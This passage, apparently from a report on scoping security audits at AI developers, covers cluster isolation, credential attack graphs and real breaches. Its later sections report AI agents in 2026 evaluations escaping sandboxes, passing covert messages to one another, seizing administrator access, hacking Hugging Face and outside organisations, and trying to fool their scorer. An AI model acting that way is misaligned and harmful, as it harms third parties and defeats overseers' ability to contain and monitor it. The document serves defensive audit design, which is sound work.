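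Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. If an attacker took control of a server while L was using it, the server could still be compromised when the weights arrived the next day. A separate management network and locked racks reduce these risks, but the auditor has to include them in the audit to know whether they work.

### How aircraft share a computer

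Aircraft makers had a similar problem when they began to run several functions on one computer instead of giving each its own. A program that records maintenance data must not be able to delay one that helps fly the aircraft. ARINC 653, an industry standard, specifies how an operating system gives each program a partition with its own memory and processor time. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, stresses that complying with ARINC 653 doesn't prove that the partitions work.

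Another document, DO-297, gives guidance on the proof. The US aviation regulator's circular *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval* (FAA, 2013) accepts DO-297 as a basis for approval. Under DO-297, assessors can accept the shared computer and each program on it separately, building up the evidence piece by piece. *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* bases this approach on "robust partitioning" that the developer has already verified, including by examining how processor cores interfere with each other.

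Rapita Systems quotes a definition of "robust" for processor time under which no program may use more than its allotted time, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. An assessor therefore needs a list of everything the programs share, and measurements taken while the other programs load those shared resources as heavily as possible. Once that evidence exists, the developer can change the maintenance program without having the assessor re-examine the program that flies the aircraft.

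A separation kernel is a very small operating system that does little except keep partitions apart and control what passes between them. It is meant to withstand attackers, whereas avionics rules mainly deal with faults. Governments can have one evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing product security. At the top two of the scheme's seven assurance levels, the product's developer supplies a mathematical model of the security policy, and evaluators attack the product as a highly capable adversary would.

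The American requirements for separation kernels, published in 2007 and since withdrawn, also included a search for covert channels, which are hidden ways for one partition to signal to another. The leak between MIG partitions is an example. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version and configuration, and it doesn't cover the programs inside the partitions.

An AI auditor could work in the same order, proving the separation before leaving the neighbour out of the audit. The proof wouldn't stay valid for as long, because a cluster's control plane starts new jobs and moves them all day, while an aircraft computer runs a known set of programs on a schedule that engineers fixed before the flight.

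### Does the most sensitive work need its own cluster?

Some security researchers would avoid the problem by giving the most valuable models their own machines. This view builds on five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in 2024 for RAND, a research organisation. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's security firm, their report lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

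Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) described a task force of about 40 people that wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. It published its first draft standard in March 2026. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centres, alongside a RAND standard for Level 3, so work on lower levels also continues.

Under the SL5 draft, the systems with direct access to the weights would be in a "weight enclave" in a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. Only code that the developer had tested and signed could run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a thief who got past the other defenses. Because an enclave may hold only the minimum necessary software, L would have to run elsewhere. An auditor could then leave L out without having to assess MIG, containers or NVLink.

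This is the safest arrangement for the weights, but it doesn't settle the whole audit boundary. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that a developer's research methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they can't be isolated like a file of weights. B also exists to serve the public, which a network without outside connections can't do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running finished models in separate buildings with strict partitions and one-way data links. B would need a complete redesign to meet that description.

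The main objection is that a developer that followed Thiergart and colleagues' draft might have to train smaller models or wait for a bigger building. They acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under the draft, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. Guo and Tomlinson explain that developers train across several sites because a single site has limited space, power and cooling.

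A separate cluster also wastes spare capacity. At the price per GPU implied by SpaceX's prospectus, A would cost about $385 million a month. Suppose L uses 5% of A that would otherwise be idle. Moving L would mean renting other machines for about $19 million a month while that 5% sat unused. This is far more than even a thorough audit costs, so no developer would move L just to simplify the audit.

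The cost argument is weaker when the purpose is to prevent theft. Five percent is a modest extra cost for protecting a model whose theft could be catastrophic, and the SL5 draft applies only to models that the developer considers dangerous enough to need it. For models below that threshold, a reasonable compromise is to let L stay on A but give it whole servers to itself while it runs.

### What happens to A, B and L

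A shared cluster stays in scope, including the part being used for work other than training the frontier model. Servers that do other work this afternoon may train the model tonight, so the auditor can't permanently separate them from the rest of the cluster. If the developer permanently reserved a block of servers for the other work, the auditor could consider leaving out that block.

The audit must also cover B, because its accelerators hold working copies of the model. The other tenants in the cloud region can be left out if the developer rents whole servers, shares no direct accelerator links with anyone, and can get evidence from the provider that tenants are separated at the remaining layers. If the developer rents fractions of accelerators, the auditor should record a scope limitation, because the tenants sharing those accelerators may be able to affect the model and the auditor has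 no right to test their workloads.

L can leave if it passes all of these tests:

1. **Placement.** L and a training job never use the same server, or directly linked accelerators, at the same time. The control plane's records and the servers' own logs agree on this.
2. **Handover.** Before a server passes between L and a training job, the operator clears its memory and checks its firmware against a trusted copy. Testers leave harmless data behind and confirm that the next job can't find it.
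3. **Reach.** Testers with administrator rights on one of L's servers can't get to the training servers, the weight store or the management controllers.
4. **Load.** When testers run L as hard as they can, the monitors on the training jobs still raise their alerts on time.
5. **Identity.** The auditor picks some of L's jobs at random and confirms that they really are the recommendation system, using a plausible amount of machine time.

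L would probably have the most trouble with the handover test. It runs on spare capacity, so servers may change hands many times a day, and clearing and checking each one takes time the developer wanted to use. If L fails, the developer can fix the failed separation and have L tested again, or the auditor can include the parts of L that could affect the training jobs. Either way, the auditor doesn't have to examine how L recommends products. If L passes, the auditor can ignore its code, shopping data and staff but still needs the records of its machine time, in case one of its jobs is a disguised model.

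None of these results would justify leaving D, the control plane, out of the audit. The tests examine an arrangement that D created and could change a minute later. For example, D could change the MIG partitions on an accelerator whenever they were idle. An administrator of D could also start a job under L's name and attach the weights to it without involving L's own software. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the control plane a "blast radius multiplier" because an attacker who compromises it can spread across the cluster.

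Some of the evidence for leaving L out, including the placement records, also comes from D. An auditor who hasn't examined D can't know whether those records are complete. Even if the developer moved L to another continent, D would still start every training job on A, so D would have to stay in the audit.

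## How do shared credentials extend the boundary?

An attacker with the right password can get through a firewall, so an audit boundary drawn from a network diagram will leave out systems that matter. A better method is to start at the model weights and work backwards through every system that gives access to them, including by password, key or token. At the example developer, this puts D (the control plane), E (the build pipeline), F (sign-on) and G (the coding-agent platform) in the audit. K (payroll) stays out unless it can create accounts.

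### What a network diagram leaves out

A network diagram shows which machines can exchange traffic. It might show a firewall between the office and the training cluster, with one opening for engineers' work. Someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials can use the same opening, because the firewall can't distinguish their traffic from the engineer's.

Several ordinary tools cross network boundaries. Whoever controls single sign-on or the secrets store can enter systems on both sides of a firewall, and the build pipeline carries code from the office to the serving machines. Service accounts belong to programs, such as a nightly backup, and people may not notice when a program no longer needs its access. An administrator's laptop can control the cluster even from a hotel room.

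*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes how an attacker can use such connections in an "identity snowball attack". When Alice logs in, her computer receives a ticket that lets it act for her, so she doesn't have to keep typing her password. An attacker who takes over her computer can use the ticket on every machine that Alice administers. Other people have logged in to those machines, so the attacker collects their tickets too and repeats the process. The attack works even if the sign-on system has no flaws.

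### Inbound reach as a graph

Dunagan and colleagues represent the problem as a graph whose nodes are machines, accounts and groups of accounts. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can control the second. If a path of arrows leads from Alice's desktop to a server, an attacker who compromises the desktop can compromise the server. Removing one of Alice's permissions deletes an arrow. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes this kind of analysis as standard practice in enterprise security, helped by tools such as BloodHound, which draws the graph for Microsoft's Active Directory sign-on system.

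The same idea can set an audit boundary. The definition below adapts it to AI developers and doesn't come from an auditing standard. Each system is a node, and an arrow runs from system u to system v if whoever controls u can read, change or control v. The inbound reach of a protected asset is the set of all systems with a path of arrows of any length leading to it.

Taken literally, this definition includes slightly too much. If a dashboard reads D's usage figures, it has an arrow to D, and D has an arrow to the weights, but seeing usage figures doesn't let anyone steal the model. The auditor should therefore label each arrow with the access it allows. Read access is enough for the last arrow in a path, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. Earlier in a path, a read-only arrow matters only if it reveals something that gives control, such as a password.

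### The example by hand

Suppose the protected asset is C, the weight store, and that the auditor finds these arrows among six of the systems.

| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| D → C | D gives jobs the credentials to load weights |
| E → C | E loads finished weights to build a release |
| F → C, D, E, G and K | Whoever controls F can log in to any of these as an administrator |
| G → E | Agents on G can change the code that E runs, without anyone's approval |

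The auditor first lists the systems with an arrow into C, which are D, E and F. The auditor then looks for systems with an arrow into any of those three, which adds only G. The only arrow into G comes from F, which is already listed, so the search ends. The inbound reach of C is D, E, F and G.

Payroll isn't on the list because the only arrow connected to it points towards it. Someone who controlled F could log in to payroll and double their own salary, but someone who controlled payroll would gain no power over F.

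Suppose a payroll job can create accounts in F, which would also bring payroll under the nuclear rule. This adds an arrow from K to F, so payroll now has a path to the weights, K → F → C, and belongs in the audit, even though its network and data have not changed.

The importance of the new arrow depends on what the new accounts can do. If they come only with email, a thief who controls payroll gets an email address. If the job also assigns permissions by title, the thief can add a fictitious cluster engineer to payroll and log in as that person. A six-node graph can't show this difference, so the auditor would have to divide F into accounts and groups, as Dunagan and colleagues do.

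The developer can shrink the set by removing standing access, which is permission that a person or program holds all the time, needed or not. If someone in IT has to create each new account, K drops out. If an engineer has to approve each change that an agent on G proposes, G drops out as well, and the inbound reach falls from five systems to three. D, E and F have to stay because the developer can't train or release a model without them.

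But the auditor must check that the approvals work. If an agent on G can approve its own changes, the arrow from G to E is still there. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) counts added monitoring as another way to block an arrow. This makes sense for a security team, but monitoring leaves the path open, so the auditor should keep the system in scope and also test the monitor.

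### Two break-ins at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that attackers had got from a test system into its corporate email. The American and British governments say the group is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Starting in late November 2023, the attackers tried common passwords on accounts in an old test tenant (Microsoft's term for a separate directory of accounts) until one worked. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January and reported that the attackers had accessed a very small percentage of its corporate email accounts (Microsoft, 2024).

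Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how the attackers got that far. The test account had no second login step. From there, they found an old test application that had elevated access to the corporate environment. They created their own applications and used the old one to grant those applications a role that can open mailboxes. In graph terms, the path ran from the test account to the test application to the corporate environment and its email.

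An audit of production systems would have missed this path because the test tenant wasn't a production system. An audit of Microsoft's current policies would also have missed it, because the tenant was a legacy system without the second login step that Microsoft says its rules would require if a team set up the same tenant today. An auditor who exported the permissions of every application with access to corporate email, including test applications, would have had a good chance of finding it.

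A signing key marks the tokens that prove who has logged in, so anyone who has the key can forge a token and log in as someone else. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that a group linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

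The key should not have worked, for two reasons. First, Microsoft had created it in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It stayed valid because the company replaced its consumer keys by hand, stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic warning about old keys. Second, the key was meant only for consumer accounts, but business email also accepted it because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens.

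An audit of business email would ordinarily have left out the consumer sign-in system, which had its own keys and management. The connection between them could easily have been missing from the inbound-reach graph too, because nobody had granted it and no list of permissions would have included it. An auditor could have found it by presenting a consumer token to the business service and checking whether the service refused it. A graph built only from permissions therefore shows the minimum inbound reach, and the auditor needs such tests to find the rest.

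Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the thieves got the key, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the company still didn't know. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, a link to a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered its corporate network through an engineer's device. The engineer had joined through a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group compromised the device before the purchase, after which Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials. Even if the intrusions are unrelated, an audit that left out a newly acquired company until its systems were integrated would have missed a device that could already log in to Microsoft's network.

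### Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

OpenAI had a smaller incident of this kind in May 2026. Attackers inserted malware into TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* counts 84 malicious artifacts across 42 software packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware infected two employees' devices and stole a limited amount of credential material from code repositories the employees could open. The repositories also contained the certificates that show an app comes from OpenAI, so OpenAI replaced them and told Mac users to update their apps.

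OpenAI reports no sign that anyone misused the credentials or compromised its production systems or intellectual property. This is the company's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm to help. An audit limited to production would have left out both devices and perhaps the repositories. An auditor who checked employees' devices might still have picked only ones with settings that would have blocked the package. OpenAI was partway through installing those settings, and these two devices didn't have them yet.

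A supplier's credentials can also open a path. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The second started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that the attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own workload. The company that owns A, the example developer's rented training cluster, is in a similar position to that cloud provider, so it needs a node in the graph even though it isn't one of the twelve systems.

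### How an auditor finds the arrows

The auditor begins with exports of permissions from the sign-on system, the secrets store, the cloud accounts and the code repositories. Microsoft's guidance after the test-tenant attack recommends reviewing the privileges of all identities, both people and applications, and checking most closely those of identities that are unknown or no longer used. It also singles out permissions to impersonate users. A video-conferencing tool may have such a permission to work with people's mailboxes, and if the settings are too broad, it can open every mailbox in the company.

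Many companies already review who has access to what, but such a review can approve each permission separately and miss what the permissions allow in combination. *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths*, from Today's General Counsel, distinguishes the access graphs that auditors commonly use, which list who can use which resource, from attack graphs, which show how an attacker could chain privileges together. One reviewer might reasonably approve payroll's right to create accounts, while another approves the engineers' access to D. Someone has to consider both permissions together to notice that payroll could create an engineer's account and use it to reach D.

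Permissions also don't show where people log in. Dunagan and colleagues' graph of one large organisation had about 4.5 million arrows. Only 3% of them came from logins, but those were the only arrows that started at a machine, so without them the graph would have shown no way for an attacker to get from an infected laptop to anything else. The researchers collected logins for eight and a half days, and an auditor would need login records for at least as long. Otherwise an administrator of D who sometimes logs in from an old test machine will look safe.

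Access logs provide a second check. The auditor picks some dates, lists everyone and everything that loaded weights from C, and tries to explain each entry using the exported permissions. If the auditor can't explain an entry, the graph is missing an arrow. The developer has to keep the logs long enough for this check. In the signing-key case, Microsoft's standard retention was 30 days, so the intrusion may have started before the date Microsoft published. Some victims couldn't examine past activity because they hadn't paid for the more detailed logs. An auditor who will examine January to June should agree on log retention with the developer before January.

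Then the auditor tests accounts that should no longer work. Payroll has a reliable list of people who have left, which the auditor can use even when payroll is outside the boundary. The auditor picks some of these people and, with the developer's permission, tries their old passwords, keys and tokens. Microsoft warns that an attacker who has set up applications through a compromised account can keep access through them after losing the account, so the auditor should also test any applications that former employees created. The auditor should also check that systems reject tokens signed with retired keys.

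The finished graph is sensitive because it would show an attacker how to steal the AI developer's model. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data they needed was "a map for how to compromise these machines". The auditor should therefore leave the graph on the developer's premises and publish only the list of systems, redacted if necessary.

### Does everything reach everything?

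At a large company, the inbound reach of the weights might be nearly the whole company, in which case the method wouldn't exclude much. *Heat-ray* gives this objection some support. Dunagan and colleagues sampled 1,000 machines and found that an attacker starting from any of 981 of them could have compromised more than 1,000 others.

However, much of that access was unnecessary. The researchers' software suggested permissions and logins to remove, and a person accepted the ones that wouldn't stop anyone from working. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours, only 41 of 1,000 sampled machines could reach more than 1,000 others on the revised graph. Simple rules of thumb about large groups and powerful accounts left more than 240 such machines. The data describes one organisation in 2007, so nobody should expect the same figures at an AI developer. But if an auditor finds that everything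 reaches the weights, that is an important finding about the developer's security, and the developer can probably fix much of the problem.

The auditor also doesn't have to test everything in the graph equally. In an example from *Scalable Edge Blocking*, an administrator needs an hour to examine and block one arrow. At eight a day, one administrator would need more than 1,500 years to work through the 4.5 million arrows in *Heat-ray*. Software can trace the paths, and people can then focus their testing on the systems closest to the weights.

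| Distance from the weights | At the example developer | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| One step | D, E and F, with the accounts and laptops that administer them | Every control on who can get in; whether testers can reach the weights |
| Two steps | G, and K if it can create accounts | The connection to D, E or F, but little else about the system |
| Three steps | Whatever can control G or K, such as a payroll manager's laptop | Permissions and logs, with live tests of a small sample |

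Stopping at one step would take the least work, but it would miss the payroll job that creates accounts, which two steps would catch. At three steps, the number of systems may grow quickly, and each one matters less if the connections nearer the weights are sound. If testers confirm that payroll can't create an account with access to D, the payroll manager's laptop and everything that could infect it no longer matter for this path. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) similarly lets a defender assign different importance to paths of different lengths.

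The real attacks are fairly consistent with this approach. An auditor working backwards from Microsoft's corporate email would have reached the test application, with its excessive permissions, before the test account with the weak password. In April 2026 attackers got into Vercel, which hosts websites, through an AI tool that another company had supplied to a Vercel employee. They took over the employee's Google account and used it to read some of Vercel's internal settings. But Vercel said it had no evidence that they had read the settings it marked as sensitive, which it encrypts so that nobody can read them back, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). Protection close to the valuable data seems to have worked even though the attackers started at a different company.

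Counting steps is still a rough guide, because the count depends on how finely the auditor divides the systems. Payroll is two steps from the weights if F is a single node, but four if the path goes through a new account, a group of engineers and D. The auditor should fix the level of detail before setting the depth of testing. Otherwise, a developer could move a system into a less demanding row by dividing the path into more steps.

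## Must the audit include what the models can reach?

An audit must include the systems that a model can reach, but only as far as the developer controls them. The auditor should start from each place where a model runs with tools and follow every route outward to the point where the developer's control ends. Systems past that point belong to people who haven't agreed to an audit, so the auditor can examine only the developer's connections to them. At the example developer, this puts G (the coding-agent platform), H (the evaluation sandboxes) and part of I (the outside testing firm's environment) in the audit.

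A model with tools can log in to other systems but a card number can't, so the rules for payment cards and defence contractors don't need to cover what the protected data can reach. Several times in 2026, AI agents under test got into the systems of outside organisations. The developers and some outside investigators have described these cases in enough detail to check which kinds of audit would have included the system that failed.

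### Following the arrows forward

The auditor can also use the graph that traces credentials back to the weights to find a model's outbound reach, by following the arrows forward from the model. The outbound reach is every system those paths lead to. This definition doesn't come from an auditing standard either.

The auditor should start the search from a running copy of the model, with its tools and credentials, because the weights alone don't determine what the model can do. The same model might answer questions on B without any tools, edit company code on G, and have a full command line on H. Each copy can reach its own set of systems, so the auditor needs to search from each one separately.

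Suppose H's sandboxes have no internet connection, so the agents in them download the ordinary software packages they need for their tasks from an internal library that is part of E, the build pipeline. The auditor finds these arrows.

| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| H → E (read only) | Agents in the sandboxes download packages from E's library |
| E → C (read only) | E loads finished weights to build a release |
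| E → B | E installs each release on the serving machines |
| E → public internet | E's library fetches new packages from public sites |

As designed, the outbound reach of H is just the library. An agent can read the packages there, but this gives it no control over anything else. If the library had a flaw that let a user take it over, the outbound reach of H would become E, B, the weights in C, and the public internet. The flaw would also put H in the inbound reach of the weights, because it would create the path H → E → C. An agent could then, in principle, copy its own weights and send them out.

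The auditor can't draw an arrow for a flaw that nobody has found, but can repeat the search assuming that one barrier has failed, for each barrier in turn. In this example, the library is the only barrier between H and everything else, so testers should attack it first. The developer could also give the sandboxes a separate library with a fixed set of packages and no connection to E or the internet, so that a single flaw would give an agent access only to that library.

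The search for what the models can reach should stop at the last system that the developer controls. Otherwise, a single path to the internet would bring every machine on it into the audit. The auditor records that last system as an exit and checks who or what can use it, how the developer limits its use, and whether anyone would notice misuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack closely followed this pattern. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, the agents worked in isolated sandboxes with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package service, which fetched packages from outside. Many research workloads used the same credential for this service, so the service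 connected the sandboxes to the internet and to each other.

Agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April, months before the attack. In May, during training runs, they started leaving each other messages there. The shared credential let them do this without using a flaw. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

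On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same service.

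METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them, supposedly isolated from one another, joined a new message board on the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. An auditor who drew H as a single node would have missed the message board, because it connected one sandbox to another.

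The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used an account at another, unnamed company to store stolen data and tools. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

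Many of the agents involved had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either account gives an auditor reason to examine the tests, including whether the tasks are possible and whether an agent could reach the system that grades it.

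The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a cloud cluster, in activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face breach. They obtained tokens for services that manage secrets, identities and software builds, which roughly correspond to F and E at the example developer. In a separate test run, a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to become an administrator there. An agent's outbound reach can therefore include access that earlier agents left behind.

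An audit of OpenAI's products would not have covered any of this, because the sandboxes, the package service and the main model involved were for internal research. An audit of the weights might have covered the sandboxes, but only if the auditor had asked what would happen after the package service failed. An audit of the whole company would have covered the sandboxes, the package service and the network controls around them. None of these audits would have covered Hugging Face's own flaws.

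### What the investigators couldn't examine

OpenAI initially planned for METR's investigators to spend two days on its premises, and then invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says it substantially deepened its understanding and revised its report with each return visit.

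The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and concentrated on how the agents behaved. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's plans to fix them. These omitted parts are the most important ones for deciding what an audit must cover. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the package service's role and of what the agents took over inside the company.

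METR estimates that it had records of a bit more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It couldn't access OpenAI's infrastructure data directly, but it could ask for more. The AI agents that did much of METR's analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no case of these agents lying to it, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

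### Other escapes in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations involved, and a configuration mistake had left its environment open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

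Nobody had to break through any security barrier to cause these incidents. An auditor could have found the fault by trying to open a website from inside the partner's environment. But an auditor examining only Anthropic's products, or only who could copy the weights, would have had no reason to look there. Even a company-wide audit would have missed the fault if it covered only systems that Anthropic runs.

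Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents for months. A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office points out that the April incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

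The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The network boundary worked as intended, so the failure was in the limits on what the model could do once online. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

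California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, describes further incidents, though no court has tested its claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 attacks succeeded.

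IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. This may refer to the same incident. The allegation that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own infrastructure needs less proof, because OpenAI describes such access in its technical report.

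The most recent alleged escape was on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had said its teams should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the allegation is true, an auditor who checked only whether the monitor worked would have found no problem, so the auditor also has to time how long the developer takes to stop a run.

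OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, it pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In the replies as quoted, OpenAI does not dispute particular incidents.

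The table shows whether each kind of audit would have included the system that failed. A product-only audit covers the released service and its safeguards, and a weights-only audit covers the systems from which someone could copy the weights.

| Incident | What failed | Product-only | Weights-only | Company-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Evaluation sandboxes, through a shared package service | No | Only if the auditor assumed that the service could fail | Yes |
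| Anthropic's four incidents, from January | Outside partner's test environment | No | No | Only if it covered outside testers |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | Limits on a model with deliberate internet access | No | No | Only if it covered outside testers |
| Australian websites, June (alleged) | Not stated | No | Unclear | Yes, if the agents ran on OpenAI's systems |
| Training run, 20 September (alleged) | Training sandbox and its limits on outgoing traffic | No | Includes the cluster, but looks for ways in | Yes |

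The last row shows why a list of systems isn't enough. Both the weights-only and the company-wide audit include the training cluster. But an auditor worried about theft would check whether an outsider could break in and copy the model, and might never check whether the model could escape.

### What the developers have changed

Since the spring, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This change was part of a security effort that began in April and mostly preceded the July disclosures. The effort also retired some internal services that teams had shared, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights.

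Auditing what agents can reach is much easier if the developer blocks outbound connections by default. The auditor can then ask for the list of exceptions, find out who approved each one, and test that all other connections fail, instead of having to think of everything an agent might contact. The package service at OpenAI would have been on such a list. But an exception can look harmless, so the auditor has to ask what the permitted service can contact as well as what it is for.

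OpenAI's new rule addresses this by barring high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive" internet access, where "transitive" means through another system. The only exception is a cached service for specific jobs. The developer now has to block every path in the graph that leads to the internet, however many steps it takes. OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster. An auditor should check that no single administrator account or flaw can disable both controls.

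Anthropic acknowledges that its April effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a test environment that, by default, has no internet access and connects only to the model. The tester should verify this isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks are possible, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. Before starting, the tester should also have the model look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

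These practices give an auditor something definite to check at I, but they don't specify who should check it. This matters because an organisation that misconfigured its sandbox might also misreport the configuration without realising it. The practices also apply only to cybersecurity tests, but two of the early warnings at OpenAI came from agents looking for a missing file in ordinary training tasks, one of them a spreadsheet exercise. An auditor should therefore decide how closely to examine a sandbox by what its agents can do and reach, rather than by the subject of the test.

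### Would the auditor have found the faults?

Including a system in an audit doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find its flaws. OpenAI's responders had good reason to examine the package service closely between 5 and 7 July, because they knew that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it, but agents got out through another flaw a day later. An outside auditor with a whole company to cover would probably not have found that flaw either.

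An auditor could have found two problems with the design from the configuration, without discovering a vulnerability. Agents that weren't supposed to have internet access could use a package service that could fetch material from the internet, and workloads that were supposed to be separate shared a credential. OpenAI might not have changed the design, because it had chosen this arrangement to let agents install software while limiting direct access to outside sites. Before the agents misused the package service, a finding about it might have looked minor.

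We also can't tell from the known cases how many incidents a company-wide audit would prevent. They include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no comparable developer had such an audit and avoided them. If California's figures are right, most of OpenAI's incidents were still unpublished in November. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. An auditor should ask for that log, because a list of published incidents would be a poor guide to which systems fail.

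Both companies argue that tests with reduced safeguards aren't typical of how people use their models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in production. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use. This is a good reason to spend less time on the outbound reach of B, which serves customers, and more on H, where the developer deliberately removes those protections.

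### Systems G, H and I

G belongs in the audit because its agents work with real credentials on real company code. Its outbound reach is wide even if nothing fails, because its agents can change what E runs. The auditor should choose the agents with the broadest permissions, list everything their credentials open, and then try those credentials on systems that should reject them.

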